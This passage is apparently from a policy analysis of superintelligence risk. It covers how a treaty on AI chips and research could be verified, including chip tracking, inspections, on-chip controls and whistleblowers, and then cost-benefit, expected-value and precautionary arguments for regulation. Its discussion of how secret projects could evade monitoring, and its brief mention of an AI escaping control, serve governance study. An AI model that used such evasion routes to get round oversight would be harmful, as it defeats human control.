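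Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to stand out in a small workshop. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if inspectors found 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips, the remaining thousand could be gathered in one place and complete a banned training run in 12 days.

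### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because they all come from a small number of factories. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale to installation at a declared site. They would also monitor memory production. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had watched its destruction.

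Monitoring of chip factories could probably begin soon after an agreement, since a modern factory is nearly impossible to hide and AI chips look different from phone chips. China's growing domestic chip industry makes monitoring harder, because the draft agreement would need Chinese factories to admit foreign inspectors. Even perfect records at TSMC would do little to reassure an American government that suspected China of hiding production.

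Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A secret project using old chips does not get weaker when others buy newer hardware, so tracking only new chips is not enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones.

### Inspecting sites and telling training from use

Inspectors can easily confirm that a building contains AI chips, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Because the draft lets people keep existing models, it has to allow ordinary use, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

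With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could make a site connect its chips with slow cables, which would let it answer customers' questions but not train a large model. They could also measure power use and network traffic, or ask the owner to declare each job and then rerun a sample themselves to see whether the results match.

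Declared jobs should also add up to roughly the amount of work the chips could have done. This accounting has to be accurate. At 40 percent use, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations a month, so if inspectors could estimate the total only to within 10 percent, the margin of error would be as large as a banned training run.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and use, because a model spends much of this training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. If a model can do AI research, inspectors would also need to know what people were asking it to do. Companies already use automated filters to look for attempts to make weapons. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the filter covers everything would be much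 harder.

Inspection has good precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh lorries leaving certain factories, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the factories. Inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside. This would reveal fewer secrets than going in, but the readings are probably too crude to rule out forbidden training.

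The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious undeclared sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

Military and intelligence data centres are likely to cause the worst disputes. The draft allows less intrusive checks there, which would help persuade governments to sign but would also give them an obvious place to put a secret project.

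### Devices in and around the chips

Chips could eventually do some of the checking. Modern chips already have security features that can confirm which software is running or keep data encrypted during a calculation. Governments could build on these features so that chips stop working if their owner refuses to cooperate, or keep a record of their work, from which inspectors could learn a great deal without seeing a company's code.

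Current versions of these features are not secure enough to rely on against a government that controls the building and can take the chips apart. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good protection against secret tampering by states would take two to five years to develop. They saw no significant progress in the following year and still considered that the best estimate. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Adding the features to old chips could then take another year or two.

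Baker and colleagues also describe devices that sit outside the chips. Some would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, while others would take measurements, such as of power. Both governments could examine the devices before installing them, and the devices would work with some existing chips. Nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a determined attempt to fool them, and the analysis needs small computers that both governments trust.

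Remote control is also a danger in itself, because a government able to switch off chips in another country could do so for commercial or military advantage. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Checks that rely on people are much closer to being ready than technical ones. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

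The six layers are unlikely to fail independently. If they did, and each caught half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. But a secret site full of today's chips would have no taps, sensors or special software, so all three technical layers might miss it, and finding it would depend mostly on people.

Large projects are hard to keep quiet. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors. If each of 199 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so is

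1 − 0.99^199 ≈ 86 percent.

With 20 people it falls to 18 percent. A government would also choose people for their loyalty and might threaten their families, so the true figures could be much lower.

Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with asylum for their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they already can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lie detectors would add little for now, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

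### Checking restrictions on research

Restricted research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

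Many techniques that look good in small experiments on a few chips fail on thousands, and some of the most important ones make much less difference at small scale. To find out which ideas would improve a frontier model, researchers would need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Inspectors could also review the code for every large permitted run and look for methods that were not public before the treaty. A secret group might still make discoveries, but it could not easily use them on the monitored chips.

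Scher lists 28 possible measures, some much closer to ready than others. Governments could introduce whistleblower channels and interviews quickly. They could also require, say, five employees from different parts of a company to sign a statement that it is doing no forbidden research. Such statements are inexpensive, but Scher expects them to be useless against a skilled and determined cheat. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as resident government inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978.

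Automated review of a company's code could protect its secrets by reporting only possible violations, but it needs more development. Somebody would have to show that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody could trick it. Monitoring what chips are used for also needs a lot more work.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10 percent of the old effort, the tenfold gain that now takes 2.1 years would take 21. This estimate is optimistic, since the best ideas might come from the few people who carried on. But it shows why the research restrictions matter so much to the draft, because without them even perfect control of chips would delay the problem by only a few years.

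These measures could also do serious harm. A government could use the same interviews, searches and monitoring software against political opponents or against scientists whose work is unrelated to superintelligence. Scher acknowledges this danger and considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky measures.

The hardest case to detect is a secret data centre where AI systems do the research. Anyone who works on a forbidden project might talk about it, but copies of a model need only chips and electricity to run. If governments wait until AI can do most of the work of inventing better AI, a secret project will need very few people, so whistleblowers and interviews will be much less likely to expose it.

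## Expected value: cost-benefit analysis and the problem of tiny probabilities

Licences, waiting periods and chip inspections would cost money and delay useful technology. Governments could decide whether a lower risk of extinction is worth the expense and delay by using cost-benefit analysis, which they already apply to crash barriers and air pollution. This is a form of expected-value calculation in which analysts convert every outcome into money.

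### What a small cut in the risk is worth

To put a dollar figure on deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the amount governments assign to preventing one expected death. American agencies mostly infer it from choices people already make about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), adjusted yearly for prices and incomes, now puts the figure at $14.2 million.

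Suppose a policy lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. About 340 million people live in the United States, so the policy would save

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000

In expectation, 340,000 American lives are at stake. They are worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each, or $4.8 trillion at the current official figure, which is about a sixth of what the country produces in a year. These totals leave out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born.

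By the same arithmetic, a policy that cost Americans 1 percent of a year's output, or roughly $290 billion, would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 17,000.

The method works only for small risks. At $14.2 million a life, removing a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1.42 million to each person, which is more than most people own. For a risk that large, an economist has to account for what people can afford.

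Official practice has also become less settled. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions in which the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on avoided illness and death, saying that such figures conveyed too much certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of extinction for a similar reason. But officials who publish no figure still have to decide how strict to make a rule, and any choice implies a rough value for the lives at stake.

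### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Shulman and Thornley do a more cautious version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, for a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

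They value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. Then they assume that the government pays for everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit by 7 percent a year:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

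The result is more fragile if lives are valued by the year, as health economists often do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme's cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still cite, the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe many parts of it would still pass. They consider that threshold outdated because it hasn't been adjusted for inflation or rising incomes.

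The estimate of 0.1 percentage points has little evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim is modest, but it is still a judgement. For pandemics they can also draw on past experience, which has no equivalent for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century, so lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

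Shulman and Thornley also allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs for the programme. Most of the total would go on pandemic defences. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Research grants might well do that. A long halt to AI development is harder to assess in this way, because its main drawback would be the growth and medicine people went without.

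Countries could justify spending more if they worked together. On the $646 billion estimate, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. A group of countries could share the cost and all come out ahead, though each would still prefer the others to pay.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and looks for the best amount to spend on making it safer. In his model a typical person gives up some consumption now for a better chance of living through a single moment of danger, about ten years away. If *x* is the amount spent, the risk of extinction is

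δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. At the best *x*, another dollar is worth the same whether it is spent on consumption or on safety.

In Jones's baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. He finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce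 it.

These shares look too high on the paper's own figures. Jones points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Removing a third of that risk is then worth about $33,000. But GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending, but only one year of the consumption given up for it.

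Whether spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline, the same reduction would take about a third of a year's GDP, or more than $9 trillion. A reduction worth $3.4 trillion would justify spending $400 billion but not $9 trillion, and neither cost estimate is based on evidence about what safety research has achieved. A higher initial risk would strengthen the case for spending. If it were 10 percent, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points on Jones's assumptions, a benefit worth $250,000 per person at a cost of $85,000.

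Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and lost nearly 4 percent of GDP to reduced economic activity. This shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of that size, although in the pandemic they could see the victims. Jones concedes that the amount they gave up was not necessarily the right one.

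### Whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk

An earlier paper of his weighs the benefits of AI itself against extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly risk δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

where *g* is the growth rate and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today, *v* is about 6. If the risk is 2 percent a year, *g*/δ is only 5, so people should switch the AI off at once. If the risk is 1 percent, *g*/δ is 10, and they should use it until life has become valuable enough for *v* to reach 10.

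How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then *v* rises very slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

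Jones then treats extinction as a one-time risk, taken when AI is adopted, and calculates how high that risk can be and still be worth taking. In some scenarios AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, and in others it makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
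| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because they and extinction both affect life expectancy. The 10 percent risk that many researchers now estimate is therefore too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans. By this reasoning, the promise some companies make to cure most diseases is the best available argument for taking the risk.

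But the model offers only two options, taking the gamble now or never taking it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while researchers lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* adds pauses and non-AI sources of economic growth to his first model and finds that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

We can use Jones's own numbers to estimate how long a delay might be worthwhile. If AI would lower the death rate by half a percentage point, each year of delay would mean about one more death for every 200 people. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If AI would bring only a tenth of that medical benefit, the threshold falls to 0.05 percentage points.

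### Adding people who do not exist yet

All of these results hold even if nobody cares about future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that leaving those generations out misses most of what is bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. In Thorstad's retelling in *High Risk, Low Reward*, survivors of the first war could, and probably would, rebuild civilisation. Nobody would be left to rebuild it after the second, and Parfit noted that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

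In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom estimates how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 100 million lives in expectation. Including minds that run on computers raises his estimate to 10^52 lives. He concludes that people who want to do good should prioritize reducing existential risk.

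One can resist this by denying that anybody is worse off for never having been born. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills and those whose plans it ruins, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss to anyone. The view also seems to imply that it is not wrong to create a person whose life will be pure misery, so most of its defenders add a special rule for such cases.

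Discounting would also shrink the numbers. At 3 percent a year, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today. Governments discount partly because money invested now grows and partly because people are impatient. Neither seems a good reason to care less about a later death.

Without denying that future people matter, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on them, because the argument from future generations "overshoots": if their loss outweighs nearly everything else, almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries not to work on risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all, and voters would remove it from office.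 Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much. They would add measures like refuges, which do little for people alive today, only as far as those people were willing to pay.

This is good political advice, but it doesn't settle how much a voter should be willing to pay, which depends on how much the future is worth.

### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high should value the future less, because they should not expect it to last. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. It survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

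*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 10 percent a century, that is only nine centuries' worth of value, even if the Earth stays habitable for another ten million centuries.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything later, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The policy therefore gains

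(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 50 percent or one in a million. Removing all of it is worth one century, which is still a great deal but far less than Bostrom's totals. A cut of a fixed size, such as 0.1 percentage points, is worth less when the risk is high, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

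For example, suppose a century contains about 10 billion lives and a policy lowers this century's extinction risk from 10 to 9.9 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every later century, removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a century's lives, or 100 million. Among the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the same policy saves an expected 8 million. Including future generations therefore multiplies the benefit by about twelve. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, it would multiply the benefit by more than a million.

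Surviving this century is worth much more if the risk of extinction later falls. If the risk per century drops to *r*′ from next century onwards, survival is worth *v*/*r*′ instead of *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century. If *r*′ is one in 10,000, that is about 10,000 times the value of one century.

| What happens after this century | Gain from cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9.9% |
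| --- | --- |
| The risk stays at 10% a century | 0.01 of a century |
| It stays at 10% for 50 more centuries, then falls to 0.01% | About 0.06 of a century |
| It falls to 0.01% next century | 10 centuries |

The extinction risk has to fall soon, because if it stays at 10 percent a century, humanity has only about a half-percent chance of surviving another 50 centuries. Philosophers call the idea that we live in a short, dangerous period the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for it.

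Advanced AI may be the best candidate for such evidence. People have to learn to control superintelligence only once, and if they succeed, the superintelligence might help protect them from other dangers, such as engineered viruses. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, stay dangerous for as long as anybody has them. But a company or government could build a badly designed superintelligence in any later century, so the danger would end only if somebody permanently prevented that. Anyone who argues for AI safety from the enormous value of the future therefore also needs to explain how the world would stay safe afterwards.

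### Pascal's mugging

If the future holds 10^16 lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. A government that cared only about the expected total should therefore be willing to let nearly ten million people die to achieve that reduction. On Thorstad's assumption of a constant 10 percent risk, the same reduction saves about 100 lives in expectation. Many people would doubt that any official could detect such a small change, let alone justify letting millions die for it.

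Philosophers call the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain moderate one "fanaticism". Yudkowsky popularized the problem as "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom made it into a short dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, but the mugger answers that he can always name a reward big enough to compensate. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion, the mugger need only promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, and he claims to have magical powers that let him provide this as extra years of happy life. Pascal calculates that giving up the wallet has the higher expected value, so he hands it over.

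Bigger promises are harder to believe, but this protects Pascal from being swayed by them only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. That may well happen with a stranger in an alley, but it isn't guaranteed for every claim about the future of humanity.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative to expected value also has an unpleasant feature. The problem appears in a chain of small trades.

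Start with a prize that somebody is certain to get, such as one more year of happy life. Offer to multiply the prize by ten in return for a slightly lower chance of winning it, 99 percent of what it was before. Ten happy years with a probability of 99 percent seems clearly better than one for certain. Then make the same offer again, for a hundred years with a probability of 98 percent. Each trade makes the expected value 9.9 times larger. After *n* trades the probability is 0.99^*n*, and it reaches one in a million when

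*n* = ln(1,000,000) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 1,375.

By then the prize is 10^1375 years of life. Someone who accepts every trade has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death, and can keep trading until the chance of getting the prize is as small as anyone likes. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends this.

Under a timid theory, people should stop somewhere along the chain and turn down a far larger prize to avoid a 1 percent fall in the chance of winning, even if the prize were multiplied by a billion instead of ten. This is easier to accept for one person's pleasures than for lives. A ceiling on the value of consumption, like the one in Jones's model, seems reasonable because a billionaire hardly notices another million dollars, but a ceiling on the value of lives would mean that saving a million people mattered less because many others were already safe. Jones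 puts no ceiling on the number of people or years. When he gives the distant future more weight, an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich and halves the death rate becomes worth a 91 percent risk of extinction, even with γ at 3.

The remaining option is to approve of every trade and still deny that the last gamble is better than the certain year. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. A person with such preferences would pay a little for each trade, pay again to get the certain year back, and then be willing to repeat the whole sequence.

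### The defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that we should accept the reckless option. In one of his arguments, someone must choose between a certain good and a tiny chance of an enormous one, and is very unsure how many happy people once lived in the Indus Valley. Nothing she does can affect them, but their lives are part of the total value of the world. If she is uncertain enough about that total, the gamble can give her at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some totals. That looks like a conclusive reason to take the gamble. Yet if she rejects fanaticism, she knows that once she learned the true number of people, whatever it was, she would prefer the safe option. Wilkinson finds it absurd for her choice to depend on archaeology in this way.

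Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and a similar one from Beckstead and Thomas, that timid theories let distant times and places affect what we should do here. He finds neither persuasive. Their general principles, such as the principle that people should now prefer whatever they know they would prefer after learning more, are inconsistent with fanaticism once some gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes. Narrower versions avoid the conflict but are less obviously true. Accepting fanaticism and rejecting it therefore both require giving up something that seemed like common sense.

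### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating any probability below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. He chose that figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about dying before tomorrow. Monton's threshold is far lower, about one in two quadrillion, and he allows that other people may reasonably choose a different one.

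Anyone who ignores probabilities below some threshold can refuse the mugger, but they then face the difficulty of choosing the threshold. Monton's threshold hardly constrains arguments about extinction. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10^16 lives is above it, and is worth ten lives in expectation.

Buffon's threshold rules out much more, including things that plainly matter. Suppose 2,000 engineers could each lower the risk of a disaster by one in a million by rechecking their work. The threshold would let each of them skip the check, and if they all did, the risk would be 0.2 percentage points higher than necessary. The result also depends on how finely someone divides up the danger. A thousand different ways for an AI system to escape and kill everyone might each have a probability below one in 10,000, while the chance that at least one of them happens is several percent. To avoid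 these problems, a person would have to group similar outcomes and similar choices before applying the threshold, and there is no agreed way to group them.

### Whether the probabilities in AI policy are tiny

Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is far above any threshold in this debate. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion disagrees about the evidence, but that disagreement doesn't show that people who believe the published estimates are fanatics.

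But one decision can have a very small effect on the risk. Suppose 100,000 people working on safety and policy could together lower the risk from 10 to 5 percent, and that each contributed equally. Each person would then lower it by one in two million. This is below Buffon's threshold, yet the expected benefit is 4,000 lives, which is enough to justify a career even if we count only the 8 billion people alive today.

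Voting is similar. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American had on average about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Voting for the good of the country differs from giving in to the mugger because everyone understands how votes decide elections, and enough votes certainly do decide them. If a million people gave the mugger their wallets, his magic would be no more likely to be real. AI safety work is somewhere between the two. Many people's efforts could together have a large effect if alignment research can succeed, but very little if the problem is too hard or never existed.

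Whole policies resemble Pascal's mugging less than individual careers do. A licensing law or treaty that did what its supporters hope would reduce the risk by much more than the one in 17,000 needed to justify a cost of 1 percent of a year's output. Even a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point would be enough, because the expected reduction would be one in 10,000. Arguments begin to look fanatical when they accept huge and certain harm, such as a war over a data centre, for a minute reduction in risk, and rely on 10^16 future lives to outweigh that harm.

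A harder problem for expected value is that the same policy might raise the risk. A unilateral American pause might give safety researchers time, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the pause has a 30 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 25 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.05 points, worth $2.4 trillion in American lives. Swapping the two probabilities would turn that into an expected loss of $2.4 trillion. Nobody can estimate either probability to within five points, so the calculation cannot show whether the pause is a very good idea or a very bad one.

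## Precaution when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government learns little from an expected-value calculation if swapping two guesses turns a policy's large expected gain into an equally large loss. It could instead use a decision rule that needs only rough probabilities, or none.

Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as in roulette. They speak of uncertainty when people know the outcomes but have only vague probabilities for them, or none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds ignorance, in which people cannot even list the outcomes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) also describes "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know, for example, only that a probability is between 1 and 10 percent. Anyone who gives some weight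 to the forecasts of extinction from AI probably faces bounded uncertainty. Someone who thinks the forecasts are worthless, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, faces something much closer to pure uncertainty.

### Three precautionary rules

"The precautionary principle" is really a family of rules. Three of them matter most here:

1. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is the weak rule that governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
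2. Choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This is maximin, short for "maximise the minimum".
3. When catastrophe is possible, take precautions against the worst-case scenarios. This is the rule that Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends.

The weak rule excludes the bad argument that governments should wait for proof, but it does not determine which policy they should adopt. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who only wants companies to publish their safety plans could both accept the rule, and they would then argue about which measures are cost-effective.

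The maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can be applied without probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely any of these outcomes is, taking the second option seems sensible.

Sunstein's rule is less strict than maximin because it leaves open how much precaution to take. Two of the reasons for it are human failings that matter even when the probabilities are known. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help much later. The third reason is that the probabilities are sometimes unknown, a case Sunstein had already linked to maximin in *Laws of Fear*.

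### When maximin is reasonable

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, so people give up the chance of 15 to avoid a fall from 6 to 5. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's work on justice:

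1. People cannot give the outcomes reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI meets the third condition, since hardly anyone would call extinction acceptable. It meets the first for people who distrust the forecasts, though Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually at least put limits on a probability. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the argument that a superintelligence would escape control, which many AI researchers take seriously and some reject.

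The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, wealth and safety. People would miss those gains less if narrow AI could still deliver many of them. The cautious option also has to guarantee its minimum outcome, which a treaty cannot do if one government could secretly break it.

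Steel raises a different objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Almost every decision rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so Gardiner's conditions pick out the easy cases and give little help with the hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule could capture what people mean by precaution.

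Jon Elster used maximin to argue against nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. That is only a weak reason for care in using maximin, because a precaution against an unlikely disaster will usually look unnecessary afterwards.

### Prohibit, pace or race

Which catastrophes people list makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Extinction is worth 0, life without superintelligence is worth 60, and the best possible future is worth 100.

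| Option | Nobody can learn to control superintelligence | People can learn to control it | People can learn to control it, but delay brings another catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Pace | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Race | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose at first that only the two worlds in the left and middle columns are possible. Prohibition is then the maximin choice, because it is never worth less than 60, while pacing and racing could both end in extinction. It would still be the maximin choice if life without superintelligence were worth 1 instead of 60.

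Pacing looks useless here because the table leaves out a world in which people need just a few more years to learn to control AI. Pacing would be the best option in that world, but adding it to the table would not change the result. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and the worst outcome of pacing would still be extinction.

In the right column, superintelligence is still controllable, but a long delay lets an engineered pandemic kill everyone before AI could have stopped it. Pacing is quick enough to prevent this. If this column replaces the middle one, every option has a worst case of 0, so maximin no longer favours any of them.

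A hostile state might also break the prohibition in secret and use a superintelligence it could control to rule everyone else permanently. Maximin again selects prohibition if that outcome is worth 5, but rules prohibition out if people consider the outcome worse than extinction. The decision therefore depends entirely on how people rank the two disasters, however improbable either is.

Minimax regret is a rival rule that also needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the first two columns, that option is prohibition, whose largest regret is 40, against 60 for the others. Prohibition would no longer be the choice if life without superintelligence were worth less than 50. Adding the pandemic to the list would also rule it out,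 because its largest regret would then be 100.

### The objection from rival catastrophes

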